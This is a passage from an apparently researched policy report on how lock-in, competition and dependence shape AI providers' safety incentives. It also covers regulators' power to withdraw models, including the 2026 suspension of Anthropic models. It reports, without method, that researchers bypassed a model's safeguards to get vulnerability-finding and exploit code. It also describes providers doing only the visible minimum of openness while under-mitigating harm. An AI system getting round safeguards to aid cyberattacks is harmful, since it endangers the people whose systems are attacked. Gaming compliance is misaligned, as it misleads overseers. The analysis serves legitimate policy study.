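The slow pace of these cases supports Narechania and Sitaraman's argument for writing rules in advance. MCI sued AT&T in 1974 and got its appeal judgment nine years later. The Commission's order against Meta came almost eight months after the new policy, even though the Commission used an exceptional power that it had last used in 2019, against the chipmaker Broadcom. Stucke and Ezrachi argue in *Antitrust & AI supply chains* that the history of the large technology companies shows that late enforcement does not restore competition, and that keeping a market open is far easier than reopening it.

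A more basic limit is that the doctrine protects companies that need access in order to compete. A hospital that wants to leave its AI provider has the opposite problem, because the provider is happy to keep supplying it. A court could order the provider to serve the hospital's software vendor, but the hospital would still need months of testing to adopt a new model. The order might even deepen the hospital's dependence by making the old model available in more products. The doctrine also wouldn't help people who could not work without AI at all.

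The essential facilities doctrine also does not cover safety. The four parts of the *MCI* test concern control, duplication, refusal and feasibility, and a competitor could prove all four for a model that nobody outside the provider had examined. A provider could cite a danger as its reason for refusing a customer, but an access order would not by itself require the provider to look for dangers or give an inspector the right to do so.

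Standing rules can deal with some of these problems. Slawson wants legislation for "compute neutrality", which would require a company that sells computing power to allocate it as if it had no AI business to favour. Portability rules can help the hospital and audit rights can address safety, and neither requires proof that a provider is a monopolist.

But standing rules work only if they cover the conduct at issue. Although WhatsApp falls under the EU's Digital Markets Act, Steptoe finds that none of the Act's listed duties covers its ban on assistants, since the messaging interoperability duty is meant for rival messaging services. That left the Commission with ordinary competition law. The Act's duties did cover Google's Android, and Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* reports that in July 2026 the Commission required Google to give rival assistants equal access to Android's features. Google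 has until August 2027 to carry out most of the measures.

In the United States, a new law could also make it harder to win access through the courts. If Congress gave an agency effective power to order access to AI models, judges could follow *Trinko* and reject most essential facilities claims. Start-ups would then depend on that agency to act, and to act faster than a court would.

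## What lock-in does to a provider's safety incentives

A start-up that wins access to a model through a court or an agency also gets the model's faults. Whether the provider finds and fixes those faults depends partly on what its customers can do about them. Customers who can leave have a good reason to look for faults, because they can use what they find to demand a repair or justify switching providers. Lock-in gives customers less reason to look and less power to have anything fixed.

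Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm from an AI system: stopping, correcting, compensating for and preventing it. A hospital whose AI tool misreads scans can stop the harm by switching the tool off, provided it can manage without one. The other three responses usually need the provider's cooperation, and threatening to switch providers is one of the few ways a hospital can get it.

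### A model of customers who stop checking

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models this argument as a game between a provider and a deployer, with a regulator in the background that sets the penalties. The provider moves first, choosing how open to make its system to inspection and how much to do to reduce harm (mitigation). The deployer sees both choices, adopts the system if it is open enough to satisfy procurement rules, and decides how closely to monitor it. If harm then occurs and there is usable evidence of it, the regulator can penalise the provider and the deployer can recover part of its loss.

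With no switching costs, the deployer would recover a fraction δ of its loss. A switching cost of s reduces this fraction to δ/(1 + s), which is the deployer's effective recourse. A switching cost of 1 halves the deployer's recourse, and a switching cost of 9 reduces it to a tenth of what it would be with no switching costs.

The deployer monitors up to the point where a little more monitoring would cost as much as it would recover:

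k_m × m = κ(θ − e) × δ/(1 + s) × β(1 − p)

The amount of monitoring is m, and k_m sets its cost. The probability of harm is θ before mitigation and θ − e after it, and κ is the deployer's loss if harm happens. The chance of usable evidence is p, and β measures how much monitoring adds to it. A higher s shrinks the right-hand side, so the deployer monitors less.

The provider chooses its mitigation, e, in a similar way:

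k_e × e = λF × (H + Δ)

H = p + (1 − p) × βm/(1 + βm)

The cost of mitigation depends on k_e. The size of the penalty is λF, and Δ is the extra exposure that independent audits create. H is the pressure from ordinary inspection and the deployer's monitoring, and it has two parts. The first is the chance that they produce evidence. The second arises because deployers monitor a safer system less closely, so the provider gains from mitigation partly through reduced scrutiny from its customers.

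In equilibrium, the provider makes its system exactly as open as the procurement rules require, since more openness would cost money and produce evidence against the provider. Burnat and Davidson call it "proxy compliance" when a provider meets this visible requirement but reduces harm less than would be best for society.

In their worked example, θ is 0.6, the required openness is 0.2, and the other constants are 1. The first three rows below are theirs, and the last three come from solving the same equations for other values.

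| Case | s | Δ | Monitoring | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no audits | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Portability alone | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Portability and strong audits | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| No switching costs, no audits | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| High lock-in, weak audits | 9 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| High lock-in, stronger audits | 9 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

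Portability cuts expected harm by about a quarter, and even abolishing switching costs would leave it at 0.21. In the row that combines portability with audits, the audits account for the entire result, because audits less than half as strong would eliminate harm even with high lock-in.

### Audits, incident reports and liability

Audits work at any level of lock-in because Δ enters the provider's equation directly, without depending on the deployer's monitoring or being divided by 1 + s. Stronger audits do lead deployers to monitor less, which offsets some of the gain, but Burnat and Davidson prove that this effect can never outweigh the gain. In the example, mitigation is complete once Δ reaches about 0.419, whatever the switching cost.

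Real audits may fall well short of that. If a provider chooses the auditor, the tests and what the auditor may publish, the audit adds little to Δ and can become one more document that satisfies procurement rules. Burnat and Davidson also cite research finding that auditors need more access than paying customers get, including access to a model's weights, training data and test records. The EU's AI Act contains both kinds of check. Providers control much of the documentation it requires, but the Act also empowers the European Commission's AI Office to demand information and evaluate models itself.

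Auditors also need the power to examine more than the finished model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that rules for frontier AI should cover the large companies that develop it, perhaps those that spend more than a set amount on research each year. Some of the dangers they describe arise inside the company, such as an insider sabotaging a safety-critical system. Customers could not find these by monitoring the product, even if they could easily switch providers.

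Incident reporting gives the regulator another source of evidence. It adds μρ to the right-hand side of the provider's equation, where ρ is the chance that a report reaches the regulator in usable form and μ is the size of the consequences. If companies report only a tenth of incidents, or the regulator rarely follows up, the reporting duty will achieve very little.

Liability adds a term for the damages a provider must pay when harm happens. In the example, audits, incident reports and liability are interchangeable, since 0.419 of any of them would eliminate harm. In practice they fail in different ways. Liability needs no inspector, but the injured person has to win a case. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and doesn't require proof of fault, but claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. In October 2025, the Commission formally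 withdrew a separate proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made some of this easier to prove.

### What the model leaves out

Burnat and Davidson did not fit the model to data, so its numbers illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate its size. The model has one provider and one round, so the provider can't build or lose a reputation. The strangest assumption is that the provider loses no sales when its system causes harm. Before buying, the deployer sees how much mitigation the provider has done, but in the model this doesn't affect the purchase. The deployer's threat to leave therefore works only by encouraging the deployer to monitor.

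Lock-in is probably more harmful than it looks. Suppose a provider earns $10 million a year from a group of customers. If they were free to leave and half did so after a serious fault, the fault would cost the provider $5 million a year in sales. If lock-in meant that only one in twenty left, it would cost $500,000 a year.

The model also leaves out the fact that a provider usually sells the same AI model to many customers, so those who can leave may protect those who can't. If a few start-ups test the AI model carefully and threaten to leave over a fault, the provider's fix also reaches the locked-in hospital. But the start-ups won't find a fault that shows up only in hospital records.

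A provider with more power over its customers may even have more reason to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that chooses how much to spend on safety and then bargains with several competing firms over the price of access. A safer model saves each firm money, but the provider receives only part of the saving. Suppose $1 million of safety work would save ten firms $150,000 each, or $1.5 million in total. A provider that could capture only half of that would get $750,000 and wouldn't do the work. With enough bargaining power to capture 70%, it would get $1.05 million and go ahead.

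Tsoy's result depends on customers paying more for a safer model. A provider with locked-in customers loses this incentive to make its model safer if a multi-year contract has already fixed the price, or if customers can't tell how safe the model is. The analysis covers everyday errors, such as bad advice from a travel agent's chatbot, but not catastrophic risks.

Burnat and Davidson suggest studying customers before and after they change providers or gain new rights to switch, which could settle some of this. The EU's ban on cloud switching charges from January 2027 might allow such a comparison. If their model is right, customers who find it easier to leave should test their systems more often, and providers should fix more of the faults that testing reveals. If switching became much easier and neither happened, that would be evidence against the model. Comparing industries at a single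 date would be less informative because hospitals, for example, may be harder to move than other customers and also more careful for unrelated reasons.

### Does competition make providers careless?

The opposing argument is that competition erodes safety. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. If so, a provider whose customers are locked in could take more care with less risk of losing them.

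*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, splitting the same resources among more companies leads them to put a larger share into speed, which raises the risk of disaster. With enough competitors, companies keep racing even when they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a disaster would hurt a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

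Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much risk a lab would have to avoid before it accepted a month's delay. With N labs, the minimum reduction in cumulative risk is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ (unrelated to the κ above) is how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. N multiplies r because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The second term is the value of taking the prize from rivals, and it would vanish if there were only one lab.

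With Gan's figures, the minimum is 5.0% for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. It would be 0.25% if all the labs followed a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff. The probability of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four, against 6% under the common rule. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets κ so that three labs race at an assumed speed, so these figures are not forecasts. If racing carries a 25% risk instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%.

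Self-interested companies might still slow down without a rule. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that watch each other's progress and share the danger whenever the leader gets ahead of safety research. The firms race when the danger is low, and may either race or slow down when it is moderate. When it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium because each firm has too much to lose. Slowing down is harder to sustain if firms can hide what their internal models can do. This gives independent auditors a second use, since they could reassure rivals that nobody is secretly pulling ahead.

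#### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

A change in Anthropic's safety policy is the clearest recent evidence of how rivalry affects a developer's safety decisions. The company had promised to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped its safety measures. It dropped that pledge in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's warning that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and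 Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

This is good evidence that competition affects what a company will promise. It is weaker evidence about how much the company spends on safety, and a company that wanted more freedom for other reasons could give the same explanation. Gan's model also gives only partial support to Anthropic's reasoning. If one of three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two slow somewhat as well, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This is only 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve, but it still makes the world safer. The model holds each lab's safety effort fixed, so it doesn't address Anthropic's further worry that a developer that falls behind can no longer do useful safety research.

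The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market and relied on economic theory and evidence from other industries. It also pointed out that releasing a risky model can damage a company's reputation, so competition may reward care in the longer term.

#### Rules that bind every developer

If racing is the problem, the most direct remedy is a rule that applies to every company. Companies may hesitate to agree on one themselves, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that fear of an antitrust investigation may discourage even useful cooperation on safety.

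On 29 September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary accord commits each company to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and oversight by a board committee, but it sets no penalties. In the Burnat-Davidson equation, the penalty multiplies the effect of the audit, so an audit with no penalty gives the provider no reason to change anything, though in practice bad publicity might. The accord also doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Gan calculates that if every lab raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs would respond by racing faster, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%.

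### Would secure revenue buy more safety?

A regulated utility can pass the cost of safety work on to its customers, but a provider with more money could spend it on the race instead. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources for each company always bring AGI closer, and that their effect on the risk of disaster changes direction with the number of competitors. The Harris School of Public Policy summary explains that extra resources may improve safety when there are few companies, which is why the researchers suggest limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. (American nuclear plants, which have operated under both regulated and market prices, provide more evidence on guaranteed revenue than AI does.)

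Lock-in is a poor source of secure revenue because suppliers give up much of the expected profit to win the customer. AI labs racing each other might also give up safety testing. In Gan's model, lock-in makes arriving first more valuable, because a lead matters less if customers can later switch to a better AI system. Doubling κ raises the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 81%, and halving it lowers the probability to 49%.

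Lock-in can make a provider more or less willing to delay a release, depending on how fast the market is growing. Suppose a provider earns $100 million a month from existing customers and is considering a two-month delay for safety tests. During the delay, new customers worth $20 million a month will choose a provider. If switching is easy, half of the existing customers might use a rival until the new model arrives, which would cost the provider $100 million. The new customers might do the same, bringing the loss to as much as $140 million. If customers are locked in for two years, the existing ones stay, but the new ones sign with the rival and the provider loses $480 million. In a mature market, where the new customers are worth only $2 million a month, the delay would cost up to $104 million with easy switching and $48 million with lock-in.

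Lock-in could make AI providers more patient once most customers have chosen one. But the AI market is still growing very quickly, so for now lock-in probably makes the race between providers worse.

Lock-in harms safety most when the customer suffers the harm, can detect it and could otherwise buy something safer. A misread scan fits this description fairly well. Racing is the bigger problem when a disaster would hurt everyone and being first brings a lasting advantage. A growing market with several rivals and locked-in customers is likely to have both problems. Neither explains much about harm to outsiders, such as people whose faces appear in fake intimate images. The customer who made the images won't leave the provider over them, so protection has to come from audits, liability or criminal law.

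### The expectation of rescue

A provider that many hospitals, companies and public agencies cannot replace may expect the government to save it from bankruptcy. It then has less reason to avoid the risks that could bankrupt it, a problem economists call moral hazard.

Suppose a company borrows $10 billion to build data centres. They have a 60% chance of being worth $15 billion and a 40% chance of being worth nothing. On average they are worth $9 billion, so this is a bad investment. But if the government guarantees the loan, the company gains $3 billion on average and taxpayers lose $4 billion. Lenders also stop worrying about the risk, so they no longer restrain the company by charging higher interest.

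OpenAI started a public dispute about this in November 2025, when Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, told a *Wall Street Journal* technology conference that a government "backstop" could greatly reduce the cost of financing chips and data centres. AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025) put the cost of the company's planned expansion at more than $1 trillion. Later on the day she spoke, Friar wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI". Hours later, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions.

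OpenAI did ask the government to make AI data centres eligible for manufacturing incentives, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* (2025). A loan guarantee creates much more moral hazard than a tax credit, because the guarantee pays out only if the borrower fails, while the credit lowers the cost of building whether or not the project succeeds.

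On 18 November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the administration about any plans to support AI companies. She described a familiar pattern in which companies take on heavy debt, make risky bets and then demand a rescue "so the economy does not crash" (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI*, 2025). In January 2026, she accepted that tax credits and loan guarantees can support important industries, but objected to using them to enrich executives and investors while taxpayers carry the risk (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Wheeler (2025), in *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*, asked what the public should expect in return for such support.

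The dispute concerned borrowing, and OpenAI rejected guarantees within a day, so it doesn't show that the company took less care over safety because it expected help. But a government's promise not to rescue a provider is hard to believe if its own agencies would stop working without that provider. Lenders' behaviour would be better evidence than anyone's statements. If they charged a provider much less interest than its finances justified, they would probably be counting on a rescue.

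Dependence could weaken safety enforcement in a similar way. A regulator may hesitate to impose a fine that could bankrupt an irreplaceable provider, or to order it to withdraw a model already in use. In the Burnat-Davidson equation, this lowers the penalty, λF, and so also weakens the effect of audits. Portability would help even if it did little to encourage monitoring, because a government can more easily let a provider fail if its customers can go elsewhere. Portability would not be enough if rivals lacked the capacity to take those customers, or if the same cloud failure or financial crash had brought down several providers at once. The government could then keep the service running but let shareholders lose their money, so that they would still have a reason to avoid the risk.

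## What happened when access to AI was cut off

A regulator that hesitates to fine an irreplaceable provider may hesitate even more to switch off its model. Interruptions to AI services test whether an authority can still switch off a model and how much users depend on the service. Governments, providers and technical faults have caused interruptions since 2023, but most were short and users could usually turn to another model.

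### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most advanced model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone within hours. Its older models stayed available.

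This was the first time a government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, and officials can impose a licence requirement by letter without consulting the public. They had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. But it is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access.

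The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. It later reported that every model it tested, including several older and weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. Those were Anthropic's own tests, but the government had published no standard for judging the danger. Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon made the government's motives harder to determine.

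#### What customers did

Many customers could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, the previous model, which was cheaper. Cosmic, whose customers run AI agents on its platform, reports in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that it redirected their requests to Opus 4.8 automatically, with no downtime.

Some customers may have gone to other providers. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) tracked text sent to models through the OpenRouter marketplace:

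| Week in June | All models (trillion tokens) | Anthropic's share | Anthropic (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8, before the release | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 |
| 9–15, release and withdrawal | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 |

According to the analysis, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, took much of Anthropic's lost share. But GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, so it would probably have gained customers anyway. Anthropic also finished the month with about a fifth more traffic than it had before Fable 5 was released.

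Spending on another platform changed little. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic received 61% of spending in June, down from 65% in May but in line with April. Customers had adopted Fable 5 quickly. In its first four days, it received 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. If the order had covered all of Anthropic's models, Vercel's customers would have lost access to the provider that received most of their spending.

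#### What it cost

There seems to be no published estimate of what the withdrawal cost customers in total. Forrester's *Total Recall* argues that the harm was probably small because few businesses had built the new models into their products. Even in August, well after its return, Fable 5 brought in only 11% of Anthropic's revenue from businesses, far less than Opus 4.8, according to spending data from the fintech company Ramp reported by Gizmodo. A later suspension could be much worse.

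Security teams had more to lose. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, as saying that companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities before attackers could make full use of frontier AI. Usage figures would not show whether a flaw had stayed hidden for an extra three weeks. On 14 June, more than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban.

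Foreign customers also learned that another country's government could cut them off without notice. According to CXM (2026), the British MP Alistair Carns wrote that British hospitals had been piloting the model. An industry source in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) expected foreign buyers to find it harder to commit to American AI. Forrester warns these buyers against simply switching to a supplier in another country, because a European or Chinese supplier would be subject to its own government's controls.

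#### How the models came back

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later, and customers regained access on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the return partly to a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and these then go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models, computing power for testing them, and prompt reports of serious bypasses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a similar explanation in a letter quoted by Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI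 models*, saying Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks".

The executives' letter and the worries of foreign customers may also have helped. Rozenshtein observed early in the dispute that a long ban could damage confidence in the whole American AI industry, which gave the government its own reason to settle. The public record doesn't show how much each of these mattered.

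### Earlier interruptions

Italy's data protection authority was the first Western regulator to stop a major chatbot. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for training on that data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to training on personal data.

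Two versions of one study reached quite different conclusions about how Italy's ban affected programmers. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by Kreitmeir and Raschky, compared more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools to bypass the ban also rose in Italy. The later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 users. Less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

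Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT is weak evidence that programmers depended on AI, because ChatGPT was only four months old and other coding assistants still worked there. A similar ban in 2026 would affect companies that have handed much of their coding to AI agents.

OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o showed a kind of dependence that programmers' output can't measure. When the company launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested, some describing the model as a friend, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that share could be several hundred thousand people.

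*"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*, Lai's study of 1,482 social media posts from the first protest, found two main grievances. Some people had built their work around GPT-4o, while others were emotionally attached to it. A better model might satisfy the first group after some adjustment, but it would be a poor substitute for the personality the second group missed. Posts by protesters can't show how common either grievance was among users who didn't post.

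#### Outages

A single technical failure can cut off many services at once. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud region in Virginia disrupted services around the world for about 15 hours. The AI search company Perplexity went offline, along with banks, games and messaging apps. Downdetector, which collects fault reports from the public, received more than 17 million reports. CyberCube, an insurance analytics firm, estimated insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million. These figures cover all the affected services, so they measure dependence on the cloud much better than dependence on AI.

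Cheng, Lin and Zhao, in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, found that share trading fell during ChatGPT outages, especially in companies with recent news. Some investors had apparently been using ChatGPT to make sense of that news. But the brief fall doesn't show that anyone was unable to trade without AI, because investors can often wait a few hours for a service to return.

### When people lose the skill

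A second supplier does not help if nobody can use AI. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* points out that some work would have to "fail back" to people rather than to a weaker model. This is possible only if those people can still do the work.

The best-known evidence that they might not comes from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The centres still did some colonoscopies without AI, and the study compared those done in the three months after its introduction with colonoscopies from the three months before.

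Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI pay less attention when it is switched off.

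Other changes could also explain the fall. The study did not assign patients to AI at random, so those examined without it may have differed between the two periods. The centres also became much busier, and a hurried doctor may miss more. Even the colonoscopies with AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before the centres introduced AI. If only skill had changed, we would expect the examinations with AI to do at least as well as the earlier ones. The study is a good reason to investigate lost skills, but it doesn't establish how much skill the doctors lost.

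Experiments give stronger evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Compared with classmates who never had access, these students solved 48% more practice problems but scored 17% worse on an exam once they lost access. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented the harm.

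In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect among programmers. They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar set of coding tools. Those who used AI weren't significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without it.

These experiments lasted hours or weeks. Over several years, a profession could lose its ability to work without AI even if no one in it forgot anything, because experienced people would retire and their replacements would never have learned to work without it. No interruption so far has lasted long enough to test that.

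### Withholding a new model is easier than withdrawing an old one

An authority can restrict access to a model before or after its release. On 26 June 2026, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI gave only a small group of partners access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The government cleared a general release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Most customers had to wait 12 days longer for a better model, but they could keep using the one they had.

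In November 2026, Anthropic voluntarily paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Existing customers kept their models, so they didn't need to find replacements. By contrast, the June order disrupted customers' work within hours, and more than a hundred executives protested within two days.

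When a provider withholds a model, customers still go without its benefits, and the provider may fall behind less cautious rivals. Anthropic also chose the November pause itself, so the pause doesn't show that a regulator could have imposed one. But a regulator would probably meet less resistance to delaying a model than to withdrawing one, because few people organise to defend a product they have never used.

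Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the June order partly because it came after deployment and disrupted customers everywhere. This is a good argument for testing models before release, but testing won't catch everything. Anthropic and outside testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and the government still acted on a new bypass within three days. An authority therefore also needs the power to withdraw a model.

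The process for using either power is unclear in the United States. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) notes that the Trump administration has not published its framework for frontier models, so outsiders don't know which models it covers. Without knowing what might lead to a suspension, customers can hardly prepare for one.

### Does dependence stop regulators from acting?

The June order disproves the strongest version of this claim, because a government stopped a leading model at short notice and at some cost to its own country's companies. Italy had also stopped one three years earlier. In both cases the provider complied quickly.

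But neither case was a hard test. Fable 5 had been available for three days and customers could go back to Opus 4.8, while ChatGPT was still new when Italy acted. A hard test, which nobody has tried, would be an order to withdraw a model that hospitals and banks had used for two years, at a time when no rival had the capacity to take them on.

In the June case, dependence may have had some influence on the order in which access was restored. Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, and it went to organisations that protect computer systems and run infrastructure. If danger alone had decided the order, Fable 5 might have returned first. However, officials also had more reason to trust a short list of known organisations than the general public.

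The government also did not restrict older models. Anthropic's tests showed that Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities, yet Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. This is consistent with a regulator that feared disrupting established users, believed Fable 5 was more dangerous than Anthropic admitted, or wanted to punish Anthropic.

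A more basic problem with this evidence is that a list of suspensions leaves out any case in which a regulator decided against suspending a model because people depended on it. Those are the cases in which dependence had the greatest effect. It would be more informative to compare how a regulator responds to similar faults in new models and in widely used ones, or to read its reasons for deciding not to act.

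### Preparing for the next interruption

Better preparation would help users cope and regulators act. The most obvious step is to have a second supplier. Forrester advises companies to list every task that relies on a particular model, build software that can send the work elsewhere, and test the alternative before they need it. They should also ask which models are inside the products they buy, since a software vendor with no backup could fail too.

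Gartner adds that companies shouldn't leave the choice of a fallback to the provider. Cosmic's automatic switch to Opus 4.8 worked well, but an older model may be unsafe for a task that needed the newer one's abilities. It may be better to stop such a task or give it to a person.

A second supplier helps most when it doesn't share the first one's weak points. Suppose each of two suppliers is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both will be down together for

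0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 hours ≈ 0.22 hours

or about 13 minutes a year. But if both rely on a cloud service that is down 0.1% of the time, they will be down together for at least 8.8 hours. Two American providers could also lose the same foreign customers through a single export order.

Notice periods help when a provider retires a model for ordinary reasons. A hospital with four months' notice can test a replacement, and OpenAI's restoration of GPT-4o gave its users six more months. Notice is much less useful in an emergency, because a regulator that believes a model is dangerous won't want to leave it running for four months. The regulator could instead stop new customers from signing up, block the dangerous uses, and give a few essential services more time under supervision.

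Financial regulators have gone furthest in planning for the loss of an outside supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to have tested plans for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function. Their contracts must allow for a transition period so that the service doesn't stop at once. European supervisors can also inspect suppliers they designate as critical, and can fine those that don't cooperate up to 1% of their average daily worldwide turnover per day for up to six months. The first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Britain has a similar regime, in which the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical.

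These rules could work for AI in hospitals and public agencies as well as banks. But they would mostly reduce dependence on a single provider, because a bank can meet them by arranging to use another company's model. To prepare for losing AI altogether, an organisation would have to keep enough people practised at working without it. A hospital could schedule some colonoscopies without AI every month and check whether its doctors' detection rates were falling.

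## What utility regulation achieved in telephone and electricity

A bank with a second AI supplier still cannot control what either supplier charges. American governments have controlled the prices of railways, telephone companies and electricity companies since the nineteenth century, and have often required them to serve everyone. This history is the best guide to what regulating AI as a utility might achieve, although AI changes much faster than railways or power stations.

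### The legal basis

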